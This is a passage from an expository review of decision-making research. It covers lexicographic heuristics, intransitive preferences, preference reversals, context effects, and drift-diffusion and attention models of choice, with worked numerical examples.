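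2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smaller gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where this chance is lower.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

This reproduces the reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's problem without the person ever trading a larger prize against a smaller chance of winning it. When the choice is between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000, the worst results are £3,000 and nothing. These differ by far more than £400, a tenth of the largest gain, so the person takes the certain money. When both probabilities are divided by four, the worst result is nothing in either case, and the chances of getting nothing are 75% and 80%. These differ by only five percentage points, so the person compares the largest gains and takes the gamble on £4,000.

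The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and a colleague tested whether people avoid such trade-offs. To illustrate one of their tests, suppose gamble R pays £95 with some probability and £5 otherwise, while gamble S pays £55 with the same probability and £20 otherwise. A person using the priority heuristic takes S whatever that probability is, because the smaller gains differ by £15, more than a tenth of £95. That is sensible if the probability of the larger prize is 1%, but at 99% it means giving up an almost certain £95 for an almost certain £55.

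Changing the order of the steps or the thresholds can't explain a switch from S to R as the probability rises. The two gambles always have the same probability, so comparing probabilities never favors either one, and comparing prizes gives the same result at 1% as at 99%. Anyone who switches is therefore not following a fixed procedure of this kind.

In studies published in 2008 and 2010, Birnbaum and his colleague found that people do switch in this way. They also found that small advantages on separate attributes could together change a choice that none of them changed alone. These results count against all fixed-order rules. Defenders could reply that people use a different rule when a choice is easy, but they would have to explain how people recognise an easy choice without weighing prizes against probabilities.

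Stewart and Simpson's version of decision by sampling has the same problem. Because it adds the results for probabilities to those for prizes, a probability that both gambles share affects both equally. In the model, raising that probability from 1% to 99% can change how often a person picks the favourite gamble, but it can't make the other gamble the favourite.

In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), people also consider one feature at a time, but in a random order. The more important a feature is to a person, the more likely they are to consider it next, and they discard every option that lacks it. This explains how Savage's boy chooses between a pony and two bicycles. The better bicycle has every feature of the ordinary one plus one more, so only the extra feature can decide between them. Suppose the pony's features have a total weight of 52, the ordinary bicycle's have 48, and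 the extra feature has about 8. The boy then chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one every time.

### Letting attributes vote

Instead of putting attributes in order, a person can count them, like the flat-hunter who takes whichever of two flats is better on more criteria. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, show how this leads to a cycle with three flats:

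| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A | B | C |
| Rent | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Flat A beats flat B on location and size, B beats C on location and rent, and C beats A on rent and size. A flat-hunter who prefers whichever flat wins on more attributes will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each attribute on its own ranks the flats consistently.

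Such cycles may be uncommon even if people choose by attribute voting. Each attribute can rank three flats in six ways, so three attributes allow 216 combinations. Only 12 of these produce a cycle. If the rankings were random and unrelated, about 6% of sets of three flats would therefore produce one. Experimenters who want to detect attribute voting have to choose their options carefully, and a shortage of cycles in everyday choices would be only weak evidence against it.

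Adding up ranks avoids cycles within a fixed set of options, but removing one option can change which of the others a person chooses. Walasek and Brown give an example in which three flats are ranked on seven attributes. The ranks add up to 13 for flat A, 14 for B and 15 for C. The lowest total is best, so a person who adds ranks takes A. If B is let to someone else, A and C are ranked only against each other. C is better than A on four of the seven attributes, so the totals become 10 for C and 11 for A, and the person takes C, although neither flat has changed.

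Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. His theorem is about societies that combine their members' rankings of three or more options, but it applies equally to a person who combines rankings by attribute. We might want the combined ranking to be complete and transitive whatever the individual rankings are, to place one option above another if it is better on every attribute, and to order any two options only by how the attributes rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions let a single attribute determine the result, like the rule of the car buyer who always puts safety first.

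Arrow's theorem matters only if people can do no more than rank the options on each attribute. If they also know how much better one option is on each attribute, and can compare those differences across attributes, they can add up the differences and get a consistent order. Walasek and Brown argue that people often can't do this because the values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale.

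In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has scores of 40 and 7. The selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that no further quantity, such as academic quality, shows whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Without such a quantity, knowing the sizes of the differences is no more useful than knowing who is ahead on each one. The selectors can let one value decide or count how many values favour each candidate, so they face Arrow's problem.

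Walasek and Brown do allow trade-offs within a single value. If outgoing and conscientious people both make better teachers, a candidate's strength in one trait can make up for weakness in the other. Their position is less extreme than the claim that people never combine attributes. They also leave gambles out of their argument.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objected in 1988 that people do make such trade-offs, sometimes easily. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by only 0.001%. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule with no trade-off could produce the same choice. That is true, but a common scale can explain it just as easily.

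They argue that puzzling reversals are unsurprising if different values guide a person on different occasions. They predict, for instance, that irrelevant alternatives would stop influencing people's choice of phone if an experimenter told them to care mainly about battery life. A theory with a common scale predicts much the same, because the instruction fixes how much weight each attribute gets. If a researcher can name the guiding value only after seeing the choice, the explanation is as circular as the context-dependent utilities that Hayden and Niv criticise.

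### Whether comparisons need magnitudes

Nick Chater, who helped develop decision by sampling, restated the case for comparison in an interview with Aiden Singh, *Nicholas Chater On Behavioral Economics* (Singh, 2026). He describes someone comparing two cars, one of which is better on three dimensions and worse on one. The buyer may decide that three reasons outweigh one, or that the single reason is important enough to settle the matter. Chater thinks people can make many choices this way without working out how much pleasure either option would bring.

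Chater points out that people are bad at judging absolute brightness, loudness or weight, so it would be odd if they could do it for value. He gives pain as an example. In an experiment that Vlaev and colleagues report, participants received an electric shock and then decided how much of their 40p or 80p to pay to avoid fifteen more. They offered roughly twice as much when they had 80p. They also offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe.

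Chater grants that some brain activity correlates with value, though he thinks it mostly reflects whether something is better or worse than expected. He calls his view a personal opinion and says it is a "very open question" whether people calculate value at all.

Many comparisons between attributes still depend on magnitudes, as a defender of the value-first account can point out. Under the priority heuristic, a person has to notice whether two gains differ by at least a tenth of the maximum, which they can't tell from a ranking. Decision field theory and several similar models also need a scale for each attribute. This rules out a mind that works purely with ranks, but it doesn't establish that people value whole options, because someone can have one scale for price and another for distance without combining them into a value for a whole flat.

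Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden showed that a person who decides on whichever attribute varies most between the options can look like someone who maximises utility. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected in 2015 that this rule fails when the options are different in kind, and that people and animals face such choices all the time. Soup and a taxi home, for example, share no attribute except price. Walasek and Brown think the objection raises a problem for economists, who assume a common scale in the cases where it is hardest to see what the scale would measure. Neither side can settle this by pointing out that people do choose between such options, because a person could pick the taxi after computing two values or simply because they are tired.

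Experiments with shared attributes are more promising. If a buyer only counts the attributes on which each car is ahead, making the more efficient car even more efficient does not affect the choice. In decision by sampling, the improvement matters only if it moves the car past another example that the buyer sees or remembers. If the buyer weighs the size of the advantage, every noticeable improvement should make the buyer somewhat more likely to choose that car.

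## Experiments on whether choices fit one ranking

People who choose by counting attributes or taking them in order can end up with cycles of preferences, which no utility function can represent. Psychologists have looked for such cycles using choices designed to produce them. They have also tested whether people rank options the same way when naming prices for them as when choosing between them, and whether adding a third option changes how people rank the first two.

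### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to provoke cycles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning when the chances clearly differed, and the one with the larger prize otherwise. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because the chances in each pair differ by only about four percentage points. But they prefer e to a, because the chances in that pair differ by 17 points. Tversky drew the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that small differences would be easy to overlook.

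Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers tended towards this pattern. These eight returned once a week for five weeks and faced each of the ten pairs 20 times in all. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and at the end of a session the students played one of the gambles they had picked for real money.

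Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then requires that a student who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight students violated it, and five of the violations were significant by Tversky's statistics. One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%.

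These figures don't show how common cycles are, because Tversky had selected students who seemed prone to them. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 passed the same selection test. A student who answered at random would pass about 16% of the time, so we would expect five or six to pass by luck. When Tversky doubled the steps between the chances of winning, only six passed, and when he shrank the steps between the prizes, eight did. The cycles therefore depended on a careful choice of gambles.

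Tversky found similar results when students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among 15 students selected from 36, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% he expected from transitive students who sometimes answer inconsistently. None of the students had noticed the cycles. When one saw the record of his choices, he said he must have made a mistake, but after Tversky explained the threshold rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

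Choices can form a cycle even without a threshold. Suppose a flat-hunter rates flats for location, light and size, and gives disproportionate weight to large differences, so that a 2-point advantage counts as 4 and a 1-point advantage counts as 1. Flat A scores 5, 5 and 5, flat B scores 7, 4 and 4, and flat C scores 6, 6 and 3. The flat-hunter prefers B to A, because B's advantage in location counts as 4 and its two disadvantages count as 1 each. In the same way, the flat-hunter prefers C to B because of its light, and A to C because of its size.

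Tversky proved that if people choose by adding up the differences between options on three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive, and so free of cycles, only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. In that case, adding up differences gives the same choices as adding up each option's attributes and comparing the totals. A lack of cycles therefore counts against many comparison-only theories, but it can't show that people compute a total for each option.

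### Cycles or changes of mind

Weak stochastic transitivity can fail even if a person's preferences are consistent at every moment. Suppose an adviser lets a student suggest two places to meet, and always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays this ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use this example to argue that Tversky's test does not distinguish cycles from changes of mind.

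They propose to test whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Any ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", but never with all three or none. If a person's choices come from changing rankings, the three probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The adviser's choice probabilities add up to exactly 2. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but these probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings fits. With up to five options, some mixture always fits if the total is at most 2 for every set of three.

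The student with the striking cycle chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but three different answers out of 20 on one pair would have brought the total down to 2. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, if the student had changing rankings, chance would produce a misfit this large about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the condition by a clearly significant margin. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky's original test also used the wrong statistical distribution. With the right one, only one student significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

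Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations in four of 107 other data sets, which pooled the choices of many people. We would expect about as many from chance. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them. They added one set of gambles with equal average payouts and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student violated the condition significantly with both sets of money gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. Animals may be less consistent, since in one experiment four of 12 birds violated the condition significantly.

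This is good evidence that strong cycles are rare, but weaker evidence against mild ones, because 20 answers per pair leave a large margin of error. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of violations picked at random from all possible patterns, but a mild cycle is harder to detect than a typical random pattern. A mixture of rankings also allows a person's ranking to change over time. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore defend transitivity only at each moment, whereas a stable utility function also requires the ranking to stay the same.

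### Birnbaum's replies

Michael Birnbaum also doubts that cycles are common, but he objects to testing for them with percentages. A person whose preferences are always cyclic might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time, and the reverse the rest of the time. That person's percentages would match the adviser's, even though the adviser never has a cycle, so the test above can't distinguish the two.

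Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had instead looked at whole sets of answers. They gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and asked each question twice, to separate true preferences from slips. If a person slips with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 32% of people change their answer to a question, the error rate is 20%, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only 4% pick gamble A both times, double slips can account for all of them (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), and nobody truly prefers A.

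Very few people gave the same cyclic pattern twice. Cycles were slightly more common when the experimenters showed probabilities as pictures without numbers, as Tversky had, but still rare. Their rarity also counts against the priority heuristic, which predicts that most people will choose in cycles with these gambles. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) tested for cycles that two other theories predict and could not reject the hypothesis that every participant was transitive.

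Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for cycles is weak, but criticised their assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that the data passed an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's own tests had unknown false-alarm rates. The disagreement is about how quickly people change their minds. Birnbaum's method assumes that true preferences stay the same while a person answers a set of questions, whereas his opponents' statistics treat each answer as if it came from a freshly drawn ranking.

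Some researchers still report cycles in gambles designed for a different rule, which is to pick the gamble that is more likely to pay more. Suppose three gambles each have three equally likely payouts. X pays £2, £4 or £9, Y pays £1, £6 or £8, and Z pays £3, £5 or £7. If the payouts are drawn independently, X has a 5/9 chance of paying more than Y, as does Y against Z and Z against X. A person following the rule would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although all three gambles pay £5 on average. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested gambles with this property in 2018 and reported predictable cycles. Birnbaum reanalysed their data in 2020 with his error model. A reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, accepts that the model is coherent but still treats intransitive preferences as a serious problem for decision theory.

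### One ranking for a whole group

Researchers often pool many people's answers and fit one set of utilities to the totals. If the fit is poor, they may conclude that some pairs are hard to compare. In Savage's example, a boy finds it harder to compare a pony with a bicycle than to compare two bicycles. Si (2026) asks in *Is Complexity the Problem?* whether differences between people would explain the poor fit just as well.

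In data that John Clithero published in 2018, 31 people chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. On a single utility scale, they should choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit. Or perhaps about half the group prefers chocolate and half prefers fruit, and most people like KitKat better than M&M's.

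Si's test for three options applies the same limits as before to a loop of choices by a group. Here the shares for KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over Fruit Snacks and Fruit Snacks over KitKat add up to 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which is between the limits of 1 and 2. Si proves that these limits also hold if people choose somewhat randomly, provided that each person has their own utility scale and chooses more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. Shares of 90%, 90% and 40% would add up to 2.2, so differences between people would not be enough to explain the choices, and some pairs would have to be harder to compare than others.

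| Sets of three options | Snacks | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fit one utility scale for the group | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Don't fit one ranking for the group | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Don't fit even if people differ | 0% | 0.1% |

The images come from an experiment in which people judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. In both cases, the choices of the majority usually form a ranking, but the sizes of the majorities often don't fit a single utility scale. Allowing for differences between people removes almost all the misfits. A lenient test doesn't explain this result, because only 4.8% of random patterns would pass for sets of five snacks, and every set in the data did.

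Si also found direct evidence that participants' tastes differed. In a separate task, Clithero's participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always preferred M&M's to the bar and the bar to Fruit Snacks.

However, the loop test can miss individual cycles. When each person answers each question once, a person with a ranking adds 1 or 2 to a loop's total, and a person with a cycle adds 0 or 3. If a tenth of the group had the cycle that adds 3 and the others averaged 1.5, the group's average would be 1.65, well within the limits. So Si's results show that varied tastes are enough to explain the pooled choices, but not that everyone has a ranking.

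### Choosing and pricing

People also contradict themselves when they answer in two different ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between bets with similar average payouts, such as:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Students much less often chose the long shot but asked more for the safer bet.

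The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had too little reason to answer carefully. In 1979 they paid people according to their answers, but those who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time. Those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet only about 13% of the time.

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. There are two possible explanations. If the prices are accurate, the person's preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the long shot to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. Or the prices may not match what the person would choose between a bet and cash.

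In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash that they had fixed in advance. They then looked at contradictions in which the cash happened to lie between the person's two prices, like the $4 in the example:

| Cash or safer bet? | Cash or long shot? | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Long shot | Preferences form a cycle | 10% |
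| Cash | Cash | Price of long shot too high | 66% |
| Safer bet | Long shot | Price of safer bet too low | 6% |
| Safer bet | Cash | Both prices wrong | 18% |

At most a tenth of these contradictions therefore came from cycles, and some of those may have been slips. Most people who contradicted themselves had asked a higher price for the long shot than the sum they would accept instead of it in a straight choice. Tversky and his colleagues suggested that people focus more on how much a bet could win when they have to name a price. The contradictions persisted even when the researchers told some participants that they would play whichever bet they priced higher, so that only the order of the prices affected the outcome.

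These people may rank bets in one consistent order when they choose and in another when they name prices. If both orders are transitive, consistency alone gives no reason to trust choices over prices. A defender of stable utilities who says that choices reveal the true ranking and that pricing distorts it would need some other reason.

### When a third option changes the choice

Psychologists have studied three effects of adding an option to a choice. All three seem to conflict with the idea that each option has a fixed value, even if that value is subject to random error.

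Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported an example of the attraction effect in 1992. They offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered another group the same options plus a plainly inferior pen. Only 2% took the inferior pen, but the share who took the elegant pen rose to 46%. If we take the percentages at face value, this increase violates regularity, so no mixture of rankings can reproduce it. But with about a hundred people in each group, a ten-point gap could be due to chance, and the case for the effect rests on many similar experiments with other products.

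The compromise effect makes an option more popular when it is in the middle. When Simonson and Tversky offered cameras at $170 and $240, people split evenly between them. When they added a third at $470, 22% chose the $170 camera, 57% the $240 one and 21% the $470 one. The middle camera's overall share grew by only seven points, but its share among people who chose one of the two original cameras rose from 50% to 72%. Stable rankings could explain this only if almost everyone who chose the most expensive camera liked the cheapest one second best.

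The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes customers mainly from the option it resembles. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the town adds an identical blue bus, we would expect half to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. The Luce rule gives all three options equal weight and predicts that only a third will drive. In 1972 Tversky found that the rule worked when people judged numbers of dots, but when they chose between gambles or college applicants, a new option took more from the one it resembled than the rule predicted. This is evidence against the Luce rule but not against rankings, because people who each keep a fixed ranking could produce the same pattern.

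The attraction effect is the most serious problem of the three for a theory with stable rankings, but it has been hard to reproduce outside stylised tasks. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it usually appeared when numbers described every attribute, as when a toaster oven's durability was given as 7.2, and usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts.

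Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first described the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people can see that the added option is inferior and don't already have a strong preference. Both conditions make sense, but they limit how often the effect will matter. A shopper who can't easily tell which hotel room is worse, or who already knows which one they want, should be largely unaffected.

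### Values that depend on the menu

Theories in which an option's value depends on context can explain these effects. Vlaev and colleagues describe one such theory, Tversky and Simonson's componential-context model. In this model, a person values each attribute by its size, but also compares each option with every other and gives its disadvantages more weight than its advantages.

In a simplified version, a buyer evaluates each phone by adding up its advantages over each rival and subtracting twice its disadvantages. Suppose phone X scores 8 for battery life and 4 for its camera, and phone Y scores 4 and 8. Each phone is 4 points ahead on one attribute and 4 points behind on the other, so both get 4 − 2 × 4 = −4, and the buyer is indifferent.

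The buyer then also considers phone D, which scores 7 and 3 and is worse than X on both attributes. X gains 2 points from the comparison with D, which brings its total to −2. Y is 5 points ahead of D on the camera but 3 behind on battery life, so the comparison adds 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, for a total of −5. The buyer now prefers X. If disadvantages had the same weight as advantages, D would add 2 points to each total and the phones would still be tied.

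The same arithmetic gives a compromise effect. If three phones have scores of 10 and 2, 6 and 6, and 2 and 10, the middle phone ties with either extreme when only those two are offered. When all three are offered, the middle phone gets −8 and the extremes get −12 each, because the extremes have large disadvantages relative to each other. However, the formula gets the similarity effect wrong. A near-copy of X barely changes X's score, but it gives Y another rival with a much better battery, so Y loses about 4 points. In the similarity effect, the copy would take buyers mainly from X.

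Decision field theory can produce all three effects because it models choice as a process that develops over time. When a buyer thinks about battery life, X and its copy both gain support, so they split the choices made at those moments, whereas Y alone gains support when the buyer thinks about cameras. The theory also assumes that similar options inhibit each other. An inferior option such as D soon has negative support, which reverses the effect of its inhibition and raises support for the similar option X. Vlaev and colleagues point out that the rival leaky competing accumulator model explains context effects by the greater weight of losses instead of this kind of inhibition.

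Researchers have a lot of freedom when they fit such a model to one effect at a time. A stricter test is to estimate the model's settings from a person's choices on some menus, then use them to predict that person's choices on others. Nicolas Berkowitsch and two colleagues reported in 2014 that people with a strong attraction effect also tended to have a strong compromise effect but a weak similarity effect. A good model therefore has to explain this pattern of differences between people as well as the average size of each effect.

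### How far a single ranking goes

For choices between two options, one ranking per person is usually a good approximation, and even when it fails, it may still predict many choices. In Tversky's experiment, the best ranking for the student with the striking cycle predicts 62% of that student's choices, while someone who knew the student's more frequent choice in every pair could predict 72%. For another of the eight students, whose choices formed no cycle, the best ranking also predicts about 72%, and knowing the more frequent choice in each pair adds nothing. Most of the errors in predicting either student's choices occur because the student answered the same question differently at different times, which no ranking can predict.

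A ranking learned from one task is less reliable in another. If someone's choices show that they prefer safe bets to long shots, we can't assume that they will also ask a higher price for the safe bets when selling them. Adding a clearly inferior option may shift some choices when the options are described by lists of numbers, but added options are a smaller problem with familiar products that people can see or taste. A ranking that describes the majority in a group may also describe few of its members. If the adviser's three teaching days were three different people, two would prefer A to B and two would prefer B to C, but only one would rank the places in that order.

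## Response times and eye movements

Psychologists time people's decisions and track their eye movements to find out how a choice develops. People tend to take longer over questions they answer differently on different occasions.

### Why close choices take longer

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) asked 39 people to rate 70 foods on a scale from −10 to 10. Each person then made 100 choices between pairs of foods they had rated zero or higher, and afterwards ate the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice. They chose the food with the higher rating only 78% of the time. They chose about 211 milliseconds faster for each extra point of difference between the two ratings.

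People take longer to choose between two foods when they like them about equally. This is hard to explain if they just look up the foods in a mental ranking, which shows which food is better whether the gap is large or small. It is also hard to explain if they calculate an exact value for each food and take the larger, because that would take about the same time for every pair. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* raises this objection to the idea that people literally multiply probabilities by amounts when they choose between gambles. Multiplying 80% by £4,000 takes the same effort whether the alternative is £3,000 or £300, but people take longer and look at more items of information when the gambles are about equally attractive. Each look typically lasts about 200 milliseconds, which is shorter than when people think hard.

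### Adding up noisy evidence

The drift diffusion model explains why the same choices are both slow and inconsistent. Researchers also use it for judgements about what people see, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In the model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence about which option is better. The total starts at zero, and the person chooses one option if it reaches an upper bound and the other if it reaches a lower bound. It drifts towards the better option's bound at a rate proportional to the difference in value between the options, while noise pushes it back and forth.

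Suppose the total drifts at rate v, the bounds are at B and −B, and the noise has a variance of s² per second. Then the probability P of choosing the better option, and the average time the decision takes, are:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/s²))

average time = (B/v) × (2P − 1)

In the version of this model that Krajbich and colleagues fitted to their data, the total drifts by 0.2 per second for each point of difference in the ratings. The bounds are at 1 and −1, and the variance of the noise is 0.4 per second. If two foods are one point apart, the drift v is 0.2, and the person chooses the better one 73% of the time and takes 2.3 seconds on average. If they are five points apart, v is 1, and the person chooses the better one 99% of the time and takes 1.0 seconds on average. Without noise, the one-point choice would take five seconds. Noise often makes the total reach a bound sooner, but sometimes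 it reaches the bound for the worse food.

Response times can therefore distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice frequencies. Suppose two people each choose A over B 88% of the time. For the first person, A and B are two points apart, and the average decision takes 1.9 seconds with the settings above. For the second, they are one point apart, but this person waits for twice as much evidence before choosing, so the average decision takes 7.6 seconds. A logistic model fitted to the choices alone would give both people the same difference in utility, although the first has a stronger preference and the second is more careful.

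### Looking at an option

People usually look back and forth between two options before they choose. Krajbich and colleagues proposed that a person gives less weight to the value of whichever option they are not looking at. If a positive total favours the option on the left, the drift is

d × (left − θ × right) while the person looks left, and

d × (θ × left − right) while the person looks right,

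where d sets the speed and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary model and looking makes no difference.

The best single value of θ for the whole group was 0.3. Suppose the food on the left is rated 4 and the food on the right is rated 5. While the person looks left, the drift is proportional to 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 in favour of the left food. While they look right, it is proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 in favour of the right food. The evidence moves towards whichever food they are looking at, but faster towards the better one. On average, it favours the worse food only if they look at that food more than about 60% of the time.

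The researchers fitted the model to half of each person's choices and tested it on the other half. It correctly predicted that people would usually choose the food they looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other. People were no more likely to look first at the better food than at the worse one, and those who looked left first more often also chose the left food more often. These results suggested that looking influences choice, and doesn't only reflect what people already prefer. *The Attentional Drift-Diffusion Model Extends to Simple Purchasing Decisions* (Krajbich, Lu and colleagues, 2012) found that very similar model settings also worked when people decided whether to buy a product at a given price.

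This version of the model needs more than a cardinal scale, because its predictions depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to both ratings in the example leaves the difference at one point, but the worse food then needs only about 53% of the looking time to match the better one. The model also predicts that ignoring an option with a negative rating makes it seem less bad. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* notes that people are less likely to choose an unpleasant item the longer they look at it, which suggests that they treat zero as a meaningful point.

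### Looking after deciding

Krajbich later helped to show that the model has serious problems. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two of its predictions on data from six food-choice studies. In the model, with a θ of 0.3, looking away from a food takes 5.6 points off a rating of 8 but only 1.4 points off a rating of 2. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when people like both foods. People who pick the lower-rated food should also have spent especially long looking at it. Neither pattern appeared in the data.

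People may often make up their minds, then look at the food they have chosen while they prepare to press a key. This would explain why people tend to choose the food they looked at last. It also fits the finding that people become even more likely to look at the chosen food just after pressing the key.

But people looking at their choice after making it can't be the whole explanation. When people looked only two or three times before choosing, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the food they had seen first. A model in which looking only follows the choice doesn't predict that, and combining it with the earlier model didn't fix all the errors. Experiments that direct people's attention to one option typically change how often they choose it by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Looking therefore probably does influence choice, but much less than a θ of 0.3 implies.

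### Counting wins instead of adding up values

The relation between rating gaps and response times is good evidence that people's choices depend on graded quantities. So is the finding that people choose faster between two foods they like a lot than between two they like less, even when the rating gap is the same. Neither a ranking nor the basic drift diffusion model, which uses only the difference in value, explains this. The attention-weighted model predicts it because, when both foods have high values, the evidence moves faster towards whichever one the person is looking at. Zylberberg and colleagues instead assume that evidence about well-liked foods is noisier, so the accumulated evidence reaches a bound sooner.

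These graded quantities don't have to be values of whole options. In the theory of decision by sampling, people count how many comparisons an option wins on single attributes. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) extends the theory to choices among several options.

Suppose a person needs a lead of three points, as in the earlier example, and each comparison takes a quarter of a second. If the better option wins 60% of the comparisons, the person needs about eight of them. If it wins 90%, about four are enough. The results look very similar to those of the drift diffusion model:

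| What the person does | Close pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up differences in value (ratings 1 or 5 points apart) | Picks the better option 73% of the time, in 2.3 seconds | 99%, in 1.0 seconds |
| Counts wins (better option wins 60% or 90% of comparisons) | 77%, in 2.0 seconds | 99.9%, in 0.9 seconds |

The size of a difference still matters in Noguchi and Stewart's model, because people can overlook small ones. They notice an advantage of 10% about half the time and an advantage of 20% almost always. The model therefore needs a scale for each attribute, but not an overall value for each option. It doesn't obviously explain why people decide faster between well-liked foods, because it treats differences as percentages, so the same gap should be harder to notice between larger amounts. This is only a rough objection, because a rating of a whole food is not an amount of any one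 attribute.

Noguchi and Stewart also tested the model on choices between consumer products. They recruited 503 people online and excluded 150 who had picked a plainly inferior product in a check question. The other 353 showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Counting wins, decision field theory and another model in which the sizes of differences matter predicted their choices about equally well, so the data could not be used to distinguish between the three.

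Earlier studies had found that all three effects are weaker when people have to hurry. This makes sense if the effects build up over a series of comparisons, since people in a hurry make fewer comparisons. Tversky and Simonson's componential-context model assigns context-dependent values without describing how a decision unfolds, so it can't explain why the effects weaken.

### Where people look

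Eye movements are more informative about attributes when the options are shown as lists of features instead of photographs. Suppose a table shows the price and fuel efficiency of three cars. If a buyer works out a value for each car in turn, we would expect them to look at one car's price and then its fuel efficiency before moving on to the next car. A buyer who compares the cars on one attribute at a time would instead look from one car's price to another's.

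Noguchi and Stewart (2014), in *In the attraction, compromise, and similarity effects, alternatives are repeatedly compared*, found that people made a series of comparisons, each between two options on a single attribute. They looked back and forth most often between the options that were most alike. They mostly compared a plainly inferior option with the one it resembled, and a compromise option with each of the extremes.

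In the 2018 model, these eye-movement patterns help produce the context effects. An option that resembles an inferior one is compared more often and wins many of those comparisons. A compromise option is compared more often than the extremes, so it collects points faster even if it wins no larger a share of its comparisons.

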